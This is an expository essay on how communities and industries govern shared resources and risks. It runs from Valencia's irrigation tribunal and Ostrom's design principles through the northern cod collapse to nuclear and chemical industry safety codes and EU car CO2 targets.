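Water is usually scarce, so farmers along a canal take turns in a fixed order, from the head of the canal to the tail. When the water arrives, a farmer opens the gate and takes as much as the crops need, as long as none is wasted. Anyone who isn't ready has to wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops that most need water get it first, and an elected official called the syndic decides how long each farmer may keep the gate open.

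Taking turns makes cheating easy to notice, because the next farmer in line is usually waiting nearby for the water. Paid guards also patrol the canals. The farmers watch the guards and can vote out the syndic who employs them. The syndic has to own and farm land on the same canal.

Farmers bring their disputes to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a court whose judges are the syndics of seven canals. It meets every Thursday outside a door of Valencia's cathedral, without lawyers and in front of many onlookers. The syndic of the canal involved does not judge the case. The others hear both parties, decide immediately, and set fines and damages according to that canal's rules.

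In Castellón, which had a similar system, surviving books of fines show that officials imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest, and 42% of the cases were for taking water illegally. Ostrom used these figures to estimate how often farmers cheated. If some 1,000 farmers each had 25 chances a year to take water out of turn, the roughly 200 thefts recorded each year amount to less than one per hundred chances. Guards must have missed some thefts, but even if they missed three out of four, farmers followed the rules about 97% of the time.

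The fines were at most a few pennies. Stealing water in a dry season could save a whole crop, so a purely selfish farmer would have risked it. Ostrom argues that most farmers were conditional cooperators. Patrols and occasional fines reassured them that others weren't getting away with theft, and anyone caught also lost face among families who would be neighbors for generations. A heavy fine might have done more harm than good, because a farmer who normally obeyed but once stole water in desperation would have resented it.

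The syndic kept two-thirds of each fine and the accuser got the rest. Alam and Rai found in the laboratory that paying people to punish can reduce cooperation, but in Castellón the fines were tiny and farmers could watch the people who collected them.

Two-thirds of the people fined in a year appeared in the Castellón book only once. The Japanese villages Ostrom described had a clearer scale of penalties for persistent offenders. A patrolman who caught someone cutting plants on the common land before the permitted date might demand cash and sake. The village also kept the harvest and held the offender's tools and horse until he paid a fine, which rose with the seriousness of the offense. In the worst cases, the village could order everyone to shun the offender, or it could banish him.

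No outside authority enforced Valencia's rules from day to day, but they were not voluntary for everyone. A farmer who inherited a field in 1700 had taken no part in the 1435 agreement but still had to answer to the court. The farmers' self-government also depended on rulers not interfering. In Alicante, farther south, farmers had taken the lead in building a dam in 1594, but the crown seized it in 1739 and kept it for a century. Those farmers lost control of their irrigation again because of the Spanish Civil War, and they did not choose their own officials until 1950.

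Ostrom relied on other researchers' accounts of these canals. Historians have since learned more about them, and Peris-Albentosa (2015) argues in *Las huertas valencianas* that both her account and the ones she relied on need updating.

### Eight design principles and how they fared

The rules of the lasting communities differed too much to explain their success, so Ostrom looked for more general features the communities shared and arrived at eight "design principles". In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) later gathered 77 cases from other researchers' work. They recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully and which principles it met, and they split three of the principles in two. Many case studies didn't mention every principle, so the totals in the table vary.

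| Design principle | Successes that met it | Failures that met it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1b. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2a. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2b. Those who get more also contribute more | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
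| 4a. Someone monitors the users and the resource | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties start low and rise for serious or repeated breaches | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. In larger systems, small groups belong to bigger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

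Successful communities met each principle more often than failed ones did. The gap is especially wide for monitors who answer to the users. More than a third of the failed communities had monitors of some kind, but only one in nine had monitors accountable to the users. Two forests in Nepal that Cox and colleagues describe illustrate the difference. At Jylachitti, the users hired two watchmen, paid them out of household contributions and checked their work. At Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards and villagers had no part in supervising them. The municipality had also banned villagers from taking anything from the forest, even the leaf litter and fallen twigs they had always been allowed to collect. Few people obeyed, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study.

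Support was weakest for the eighth principle, where chance could just barely explain the difference. Critics have found communities that do well without some of the other principles. In one district of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred long negotiation to fines, and the village that managed its water best was also known for its cheerful parties.

The more serious difficulty is that researchers mostly study communities that lasted. Ostrom said she chose her successful cases because they had endured. If the villages that ruined their pastures centuries ago also had clear boundaries and cheap courts, those features would not explain why other villages lasted, but researchers can't check whether they did. Ostrom did compare her successes with several modern failures, none of which met more than three of the principles. Cox and colleagues had nearly as many failures as successes for some principles.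 Both comparisons help, but they leave out communities that disappeared without a record or never organized.

The researchers who described these cases also knew how each had turned out, and may have been quicker to call the rules clear in a village that was thriving. The condition of a resource can also affect how villagers manage it. In a study of 95 community forests in India, forests with guards were in worse condition than those without, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forest was already in trouble. Some scholars argue that the principles themselves result from something deeper, such as people's dependence on one another. On this view, families who need each other's help in many ways would find it easy both to agree on good rules and to keep them.

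### Farmers and government agencies in Nepal

Irrigation in Nepal allows a more direct comparison, because farmers run some systems and a government agency runs others. The farmers' systems have generally been in better repair, carried more water to the fields at the far end of the canal and produced more crops, even though many had only rough dams of stone and brush while the agency often built permanent ones. A permanent dam may even have made cooperation harder. Farmers near the head of a canal get the water first, and they have less reason to share it when they don't need the others' help to rebuild the dam every year. Agency systems also tend to be larger, so management may not explain the whole difference in performance.

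Nepal's government harmed the country's forests by nationalizing them. It meant to protect them, but it overrode the villages' own controls. Villagers who had used the forests with restraint began to strip them, because they felt the forests were no longer theirs and did not trust the government to look after them. Cardenas and colleagues saw the same reaction on a smaller scale when they imposed a weakly enforced quota on Colombian villagers. In 1978 Nepal's government began handing forests back to villages, with encouraging results.

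In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom rejected the common assumption that organization requires central direction. Evidence from Nepal supports her view for canals and forests close to the people who use them, but it is less informative about resources that many villages share.

### How large a group can be

Valencia's thousands of farmers do not fit well with Olson's account of large groups, and some much smaller groups in Ostrom's book failed. At Mawelle in Sri Lanka, just over 200 fishers with similar interests, who all expected to keep fishing there, could not control access to their fishery and lost most of what it could have earned them by competing with one another. About 100 fishers at Alanya in Turkey did better by taking turns at the best fishing spots. Each could easily notice someone fishing out of turn, because his own spot would be taken. Ostrom still considered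 the arrangement fragile, since nothing stopped more boats from joining.

Studies that compare many similar groups suggest that medium-sized groups often work best. In Kumaon, in the Indian Himalayas, village councils look after local forests. Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal found in 2001 that medium-sized councils did best at paying for guards. A few households may be unable to afford a guard's wages, while a large council has more trouble collecting everyone's share. Guards appear to have been worth the money, since an earlier study in Kumaon found that villages that employed a guard for more months of the year had better forests.

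*Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2013) examines the Wolong Nature Reserve in China. Starting in 2001, the reserve paid about 1,100 households to watch for illegal logging. It assigned each parcel of forest to between 1 and 16 households, who could not choose their partners. If inspectors found illegal logging that the group had not reported, every household in the group lost part of its payment.

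Households in groups of eight or nine monitored the most, about nine days a year each. Forest cover also grew most under groups of nine, by 15.8% between 2001 and 2007, compared with estimated gains of roughly 9% for a household on its own and 11% for a group of 16. Yang and colleagues attributed this pattern to two opposing effects of group size. Each additional household made any one household 15% more likely to skip its share of the work. But larger groups were also more likely to penalize members who did so, and strong enforcement within the group cut free riding by about half.

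The best group size would probably not be nine households everywhere, and only two parcels had more than 14 households, so there is little evidence about larger groups. The reserve also set up Wolong's groups, paid them and inspected their work, so they were not self-governing in the way that Valencia's canals are. But because villagers could not choose their groups, it is easier to separate the effect of group size from that of trust. When villagers do choose, they may form large groups only where people already trust each other.

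### The collapse of the northern cod

Fish are harder to manage than water in a canal because nobody can see how many are left. Fishing villages often avoid the problem by regulating where and how people fish. In Nova Scotia, Canada, the 99 fishers of a harbor that Ostrom calls Port Lameron divided their waters into zones for different kinds of gear, so anyone could see at a glance whether someone was fishing in the wrong zone. When a man from a neighboring harbor laid his line across a local fisher's, the local complained over the radio. Other fishers backed him up, and the outsider apologized, knowing that they might cut his gear loose if he didn't.

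Canada's federal government did not recognize such rules. It treated the coast as open to everyone until it imposed its own regulations, and it tried to write one set of regulations for the whole coast. Fishers who expected the government to limit licenses rushed to get them. In Newfoundland the number of registered fishers rose from 15,351 in 1974 to 35,080 in 1980, although by one estimate only 11,197 people were fishing. Ostrom warned that a national agency would never know enough about local conditions to replace the fishers' own rules.

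However, local rules alone could not have protected the northern cod. These fish spend part of the year far offshore, where foreign trawlers had taken enormous catches in the 1960s. Fishing villages could not keep the trawlers out, but the national government could, and from 1977 Canada controlled fishing up to 200 miles from its coast. It had inspectors, courts and the power to set a quota for the whole catch. Even so, the stock collapsed, and the government closed the fishery in 1992. About 30,000 people lost their jobs, and Canada did not lift the ban until 2024.

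The quotas had been far too high, partly because government scientists overestimated the stock. They relied heavily on how much cod trawlers caught per hour. But as cod become scarcer they can crowd together, and skilled crews with good equipment know where to look, so a trawler may catch as much per hour as before while the stock shrinks. If a regulator sets a quota to let boats take 20% of the fish each year but thinks there are twice as many fish as there are, the quota lets them take 40%. Inshore fishers, who waited for the cod to come to them, complained during the 1980s that their catches were falling, but officials gave this too little weight.

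Scientists realized their mistake toward the end of the decade, but politics delayed the remedy. Ministers cut the quota by less than the scientists advised, because a sharp cut would have closed processing plants in towns with few other jobs. Canada's regulator could exclude outsiders and punish offenders across a whole region, which villages usually cannot do. But it lacked a reliable count of the fish and enough independence from the people a lower quota would hurt first. Scientists still disagree about how much unusually cold water contributed to the collapse.

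Valencia's farmers had an easier task on both counts. They could see the water in the canal, and a farmer who got too little in one round could complain at the court that Thursday. An overestimate of the cod stock took years to discover, and by then much of the damage was done. Cox and colleagues recommend making monitoring the resource a separate principle from monitoring its users. The cod case supports this, because even a fleet that kept to every quota would have caught too many fish.

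### Large groups made up of small ones

On the Philippine island of Luzon, 431 farmers shared a 100-meter dam made of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock. The river washed it away every rainy season, sometimes three or four times a year. Rebuilding it took several hundred people about a week of hard and sometimes dangerous work. One person staying home reduced the labor by only 0.2%, so each farmer was strongly tempted to stay home.

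The farmers solved this by forming a federation of nine irrigation societies, with between 20 and 73 members each. The societies sent work teams to the dam, and each team had its own section to build, so the teams could see whether the others were keeping up. For the smaller canals, the societies split into crews of five to ten, where one absence removed at least a tenth of the labor. In 1980 each working member owed an average of 39 days of unpaid work, and attendance was about 94%. Five of the nine societies collected every fine for absence, and only one had serious trouble collecting them.

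These societies also gave members few reasons to fight over water. In many of them, every farmer had one plot near the head of the canal, one in the middle and one near the tail. In a dry year, the society could leave the tail section without water, and everyone lost about equally. Officials received plots at the end of the canal as pay, which gave them an interest in getting the water that far.

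Valencia has a similar structure. A farmer deals mainly with others on the same canal, and the syndics settle matters that affect several canals. The large group therefore consists of a few representatives who know each other, and each answers to people who can check what he does. A federation is unlikely to work if its member groups can't discipline their own people, which may partly explain why 13 of the 20 failures in the table had nested groups too.

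Outsiders can help create such a structure. At Gal Oya in Sri Lanka, farmers on a large government irrigation scheme distrusted both each other and the officials. A research team sent organizers to live among them and help small groups of neighbors clean their channel or share water. The organizers helped them form larger groups, eventually at four levels, only after the small groups had achieved something. Farmers began to take turns with water, yields rose, and over 70% of the officials said relations with farmers had improved. The plan worked less well where it called for farmers to build channels without pay while private contractors nearby made good money. The farmers finished only 30% to 60% of those channels. Ostrom also doubted that the groups would last, because new engineers could still take back control.

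Ostrom proposed dividing the work this way for Canada's fisheries two years before the cod fishery closed. The harbors would keep their own rules inshore, with the government's backing, and the government would concentrate on the open sea, where there were no local rules to build on. This would have spared the harbors much clumsy regulation. But the cod moved between the two zones, so someone would still have had to count them correctly and impose a lower quota in time.

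## Safety codes in the American nuclear and chemical industries

Companies in the same industry often share a reputation, much as villagers share a pasture. When one plant explodes, customers, insurers and lawmakers may think worse of every similar plant, because they can't tell which owners are careful. The American nuclear and chemical industries learned this from disasters, and each responded with a safety code run by its own association. Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Chemical companies started a program called Responsible Care after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Reactors became much more reliable under the nuclear code, but the main studies of the chemical code found no sign that it reduced members' pollution.

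### What one firm's accident costs the others

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) measured the financial effect of this shared reputation. It tracked the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the value of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. In the five years after Bhopal, the loss was about 1.1%, roughly what firms lost from their own accidents over the whole period. After Responsible Care began, the loss was negligible. Accidents explain only a small part of the movement in share prices, but the pattern held in several checks, including one for whether investors had simply forgotten Bhopal.

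Governments and insurers also treated the industry as a single group. The United States government could not tell which firms had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers for the cleanup. After Bhopal, some insurers became wary of any business that handled chemicals, even harmless ones.

A shared reputation gives each firm a strong reason to care how the others run their plants, but a much weaker reason to run its own plants better, because a careless owner bears only a small part of the loss it risks for the whole industry. The same is true of the threat of a new law. The other firms would be willing to pay to stop the carelessness, but they first have to find out which firm is skimping on safety and then find a way to put pressure on it.

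### How nuclear operators police one another

The institute's founding chairman recalled that after Three Mile Island the operators realized that an event at any American plant would affect all the others. "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," he said. This fear was reasonable, since federal regulators approved no new nuclear plants for decades after the accident. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of the institute, takes its title from the chairman's remark and presents the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

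All the utilities with nuclear plants joined, more than 50 at the start. Mergers later reduced the number, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts 27 members in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The utilities fund and oversee the institute, but they also gave it the authority to pressure any one of them.

Every two years or so, a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities spends about two weeks watching how a plant operates. Between visits, the institute collects data on everything from single components to a plant's monthly output, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). A company with three reactors can compare them with each other and with the rest of the industry. Reviewers record each serious gap they find as an "area for improvement". The institute also grades each site from 1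 (the best) to 4, but does not publish the grades. Secrecy probably makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes, but the public has to take the results on trust.

The head of the institute presents the grades at a meeting of the utilities' chief executives, where those with poor grades have to face their peers. Attendance is mandatory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Having to answer for a plant in front of peers gives a chief executive a reason to read its reports. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

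A poor grade can also raise a utility's insurance premiums. INPO's *Our Partners* lists Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers property damage, decontamination and interruptions to the electricity supply. The utilities own this insurer together and share its losses, and it considers the institute's assessments when it sets premiums. They can therefore charge a careless member more before an accident happens.

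#### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of this pressure without the regulator. In December 1984 the institute's reviewers found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* compiled by Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group. The next year a federal inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. On March 31, 1987, after learning that control-room staff often slept on duty, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The institute then sent the company a scathing assessment of its senior management, and the chairman and president left. The reactors did not restart until 1989.

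The institute noticed the decline more than two years before the shutdown but failed to reverse it. Its criticism had more influence once the company was losing money every day under a federal order. This is evidence against the Claims Journal article's view that the institute's effectiveness does not come from federal authority and costly penalties.

In other cases the institute itself has gone to the regulator. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the institute had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Two referrals in about 20 years are not many, but a utility that ignored the institute knew that the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", might see the institute's assessment and close the plant.

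### How much credit the institute deserves

A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 but fewer than two a year by 1990. The country has not had another accident like Three Mile Island, although this is weaker evidence of improved safety than it sounds. According to a statement in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, the NRC had put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about even. At those odds, there was about a 50% chance of two decades without one even if safety had not improved.

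The United States also had a near miss in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor. Only a thin inner lining was left to hold in the cooling water. Neither the institute nor the NRC had caught the problem in time.

No similar utility stayed out of the institute, so there are no non-members to compare with its members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators everywhere learned from the accident. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's lobby group, NEI, credits the utilities, the institute, a strong independent regulator, and the regulator's focus on the biggest risks, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

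Money must also have played a part, because an idle reactor earns nothing. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Most of that gain came in the 1990s, when owners were preparing for competition in electricity markets and the institute was already more than ten years old. Unplanned shutdowns fell earlier, so the institute's work is a more plausible cause of that improvement, but the new federal rules are an equally plausible one.

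Critics doubted that the regulator was as strong as the lobby group later claimed. POGO quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the commission had given in to the industry and had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The NRC could evidently still close a plant, since it shut down Peach Bottom that year. But if the critics were right about its everyday supervision, the institute's reviewers were doing some work that the government had neglected.

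### A code without penalties

By the late 1980s the American public distrusted the whole chemical industry. The share of people with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In the industry's own polls, hardly anyone distinguished between companies except people living within a few miles of a plant. The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership.

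Members had to follow ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 practices. They had to run certain programs and employ certain specialists, but the codes set no limits on pollution, and each company chose its own targets. One code called for the "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet such a requirement by using less paper in its offices.

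The association did almost no monitoring of its own. Each company assessed itself once a year and sent in the results, signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited the penalties that competitors could agree to impose on each other. Expulsion would have been a weak penalty anyway because, as the policy researcher Jennifer Nash notes, firms can benefit from an association's lobbying without belonging to it.

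#### The effect on pollution

King and Lenox could measure the results because American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. They collected reports up to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size and type normally released in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that amount.

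Members tended to be large, well-known companies that concentrated on chemicals. Olson would have expected this, since such companies had the most to gain from a better reputation for the industry. (King and Lenox asked business students which names were well known.) But members also polluted more than other firms in the same line of business. Some may have joined to learn from cleaner companies, and others to look better than they were.

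After the program began, members improved more slowly than nonmembers. But when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap became too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Their data therefore give good reason to doubt that the program helped, but much less reason to think it did harm. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 nonmembers cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that public pressure and more efficient production explained most of the industry's progress.

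Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of a later paper, found two weaknesses in this work. Few firms joined or left during the period, so comparisons of firms before and after joining were imprecise. The data on changes in production were also poor. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the new level as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also tried to account for firms choosing whether to join. If firms with the worst pollution problems join to get help, members will look bad even if the program works. They therefore looked at pressures on a firm's other plants. For example, if local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana enters the program too, for reasons unrelated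 to pollution in Louisiana. They used differences in these pressures to estimate the effect of membership itself on a plant. The method fails if the work in New Jersey also makes a cleanup in Louisiana cheaper, a possibility they tested for.

The final paper, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by nonmembers. Pollution from all the plants fell by about 4% a year, so membership offset nearly four years of reductions. One possible reason is that some companies put less effort into reducing pollution once membership had reassured neighbors and regulators.

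#### The effect on accidents

The evidence on accidents is more favorable to the program. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants of nonmembers, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% from the same baseline. Both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents, but they are too far apart to establish by how much.

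Members may have done better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion at a plant directly hurts the company that owns it. It can kill employees, destroy the plant and make front-page news. A company that learns a safer procedure at an association workshop therefore has good reason to use it, even if nobody checks. Routine emissions mostly harm other people and rarely make the news. In the terms of the two neighbors' meadow, much of accident prevention is worth a company's effort whatever the others do, while cutting pollution is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. A code without penalties can help with the first kind of problem by spreading information.

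### Adding outside auditors

The association tried peer review in 1996, but the reviewers checked whether a company had suitable management systems, not whether it obeyed the law. In 1992 a public interest group had tested the program's promise of openness by telephoning 192 member plants with nine questions about their policies, and only about one in ten answered them all. When the group repeated the test in 1998, after peer review had begun, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information the program required (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

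In 2002 the association agreed to require certification by independent auditors, partly because of the research on its results. Andrew King's article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, cites a federal report crediting King and Lenox's work with a direct role in the reform. From 2005 auditors visited each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years.

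Third-party certification should have helped if the program's main weakness had been a lack of outside checks. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants owned by members and nonmembers from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Both studies could have missed small benefits, since serious accidents are rare and emissions vary a good deal from year to year.

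The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing goals, but they did not require any particular level of pollution, so a company with modest goals could pass. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, also report that government rules covered 75% of the program's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Auditors could change little where the law already required these activities. Over 1995 to 2010 as a whole, the data no longer showed members with a better accident record than other companies, either because the program had its effect early or because the rest of the industry had caught up.

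### Why the results differed

Nuclear operators had far more to lose from one another's mistakes than chemical firms did. A second meltdown could have ended the nuclear industry, while the average chemical accident lowered other chemical firms' share prices by about 1%, even when public fear of the industry was at its height. Ordinary pollution probably did less damage. The chemical association could also repair the industry's reputation without making the plants any cleaner. King and Lenox contrast this with a fishing community, which can't restore its stock of fish by changing public opinion. The association spent millions on advertising and helped members respond quickly after accidents, and members gave thousands of plant tours. Barnett and King found that an accident at a member firm did less damage to the rest of the industry once the program had begun, and that nonmembers benefited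 as much as members.

The nuclear operators were also fewer and more alike. They all ran reactors to make electricity, and in the institute's early years most sold it as local monopolies at prices that state regulators set. A utility could therefore share its safety methods with another without helping a rival, and could usually pass the cost of safety measures on to customers. About 180 companies belonged to the chemical association, and many competed with each other. They made different products with different hazards, so it was harder to write one specific standard for all of them. More than 1,300 chemical firms, with about two-thirds of the plants, remained outside the program and could undercut any member that spent heavily on cleaning up.

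The chemical industry had poorer results than the nuclear industry because its companies faced weaker consequences for performing badly. A nuclear executive whose plant did badly faced other executives who had a large stake in the plant, an insurer they owned together, and a regulator who could close it. A chemical executive might get an offer of help from the association. A lack of information can't explain the difference, since anyone could look up a chemical plant's reported emissions, while the nuclear institute kept its grades private. Similarly, in Fehr and Gächter's laboratory, contributions did not rise when group members could see what each of the others gave but could not punish them.

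King and Lenox concluded that an industry code probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm and have no stake in the outcome. The institute's reviewers were informed but not outsiders, and the NRC supplied the independent authority. The people who audited chemical plants after 2005 were outsiders, but they could not impose a standard of performance. A comparison of only two industries cannot show how much the penalties mattered and how much the nuclear operators would have achieved anyway because they were few, similar and afraid of the same thing.

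The institute may soon have to deal with companies that don't join, as the chemical association always has. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several startups planning to build new kinds of reactors are reluctant to become members. At least one such company, TerraPower, has joined (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). Startups that stay out would still need federal licenses, but they would avoid the institute's reviews while benefiting from the reputation its members have built. An accident at one of their reactors could seriously harm every utility.

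### When companies keep their promises

A regulator's influence on such promises depends on more than how forcefully it threatens companies. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to checking their own compliance by taking part in a federal program that offered lower penalties to companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which of these plants kept that commitment.

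Plants were more likely to keep a commitment to police themselves when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, but also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of penalties. A company that promises to police itself only because it is about to be punished may mainly want to end the immediate pressure. Frequent inspections keep up the pressure after the promise and reassure the company that its competitors have to comply too.

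Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. This is a serious problem for a program such as Responsible Care, which attracted many of the heavier polluters. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace inspections and penalties, especially for the companies that most need to improve.

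## European car makers' promise on carbon dioxide and the law that replaced it

In 1998, European car makers promised to reduce the carbon dioxide (CO2) that new cars emit, and when they fell behind, the European Union (EU) imposed a legal limit. Officials used much the same laboratory test from 2000 to 2020, so results under the promise and under the law are fairly easy to compare. Emissions in the laboratory fell more than twice as fast once a law was coming, but emissions on the road fell very little until 2020.

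### One target for the whole association

The European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) had a dozen or so members, which made about four-fifths of the new cars sold in the EU. They promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to 140 grams per kilometer by 2008, from about 186 in 1995. (A petrol car that emits 140 grams burns about six liters per 100 kilometers.) The Japanese and Korean associations promised to reach the same figure by 2009. The three associations together accounted for more than 99% of sales, so outsiders could hardly undercut them. Competition law had been an obstacle for American chemical companies, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, examined ACEA's commitment and found no problem, according to the EU's research news service, CORDIS.

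The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) sets out the terms. ACEA's members had to reach the target collectively. Individually, each member only had to put models emitting 120 grams or less on the market by 2000, and it did not have to sell many of them. The Commission and ACEA would monitor progress together. If ACEA missed the target or made too little progress, the Commission intended to propose a law, unless it was satisfied that the causes were beyond ACEA's control.

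These terms gave a single company little reason to act. If a company with a tenth of ACEA's sales spent heavily to cut its own average by 10 grams, the association's average would fall by only 1 gram.

The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) gives the official results.

| Year | All new cars (g/km) | ACEA members' cars (g/km) | Diesel share of new cars |
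|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 172.2 | 170.4 | 31.0% |
| 2001 | 169.7 | 168.2 | 35.9% |
| 2002 | 167.2 | 165.6 | 40.7% |
| 2003 | 165.5 | 163.7 | 44.4% |
| 2004 | 163.4 | 161.8 | 47.9% |
| 2005 | 162.4 | 161.1 | 49.1% |
| 2006 | 161.3 | 160.8 | 50.3% |
| 2007 | 158.7 | 158.1 | 51.9% |
| 2008 | 153.6 | 153.4 | 51.3% |
| 2009 | 145.7 | 146.2 | 45.1% |

ACEA made about 70% of the promised cut and missed its target by 13.4 grams. The Commission used to take 0.7% off these figures to allow for a change in the test after 1998, but that would have reduced the shortfall by only about a gram. The Japanese and Korean makers came closer, averaging 143.6 and 142.8 grams in 2009, although by then a recession was pushing buyers toward smaller cars.

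The agreement had a milestone of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, which ACEA beat, but it was too easy to give much warning. A group that only just reached 165 grams would have had to cut 5 grams a year for the next five years, and ACEA's average had been falling by about 2. The European Commission had always expected faster cuts in the later years, but in its review of the 2004 data it called the growing size of the cuts still needed "a cause of concern". ACEA by then needed to cut about 5.5 grams a year, and it cut 1.2 a year over the next three years. In February 2007, almost two years before the deadline, the Commission announced that it would propose a law.

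### A target and a fine for each company

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a limit of 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre for the average new car and gave each manufacturer its own target. Companies that sold heavier cars got higher targets, and small manufacturers could apply for easier ones. The law covered imports as well as cars made in Europe. It counted 65% of a company's new cars in 2012, rising to all of them in 2015. The limit was due to fall to 95 grams in 2020. Every year the Commission had to publish how far each company was above or below its target.

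Until 2018, a company that missed its target paid €5 per car for the first gram over the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. Since 2019, the penalty has been €95 per car for every gram over the target. The money goes into the EU's general budget.

Suzuki, for example, exceeded its 2020 target by 10.4 grams, according to figures that Electrek (2024) quotes. At €95 a gram, its fine was €988 per car, or about €159 million for the 160,570 cars counted. Volkswagen missed its target by only 0.75 grams but sold so many cars that it paid more than €100 million, according to Automotive News Europe.

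Companies can also form a pool, which the Commission treats as a single manufacturer. A company with clean cars can then charge a company with dirtier ones for improving their joint average, so the cuts can happen wherever they are cheapest. As under ACEA's promise, only the group's average matters, but the pool's members have to name a company that will pay the fine if the pool misses its target.

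*CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in Europe* (Tietge, Dornoff and Mock, 2024) calculates how fast the average laboratory result changed in each period.

| Period | Change per year (g/km) | What manufacturers faced |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | −1.9 | The voluntary promise |
| 2007–2015 | −4.9 | A law on its way, then in force |
| 2015–2019 | +0.7 | No stricter target until 2020 |
| 2019–2020 | −14 | The 95-gram target |

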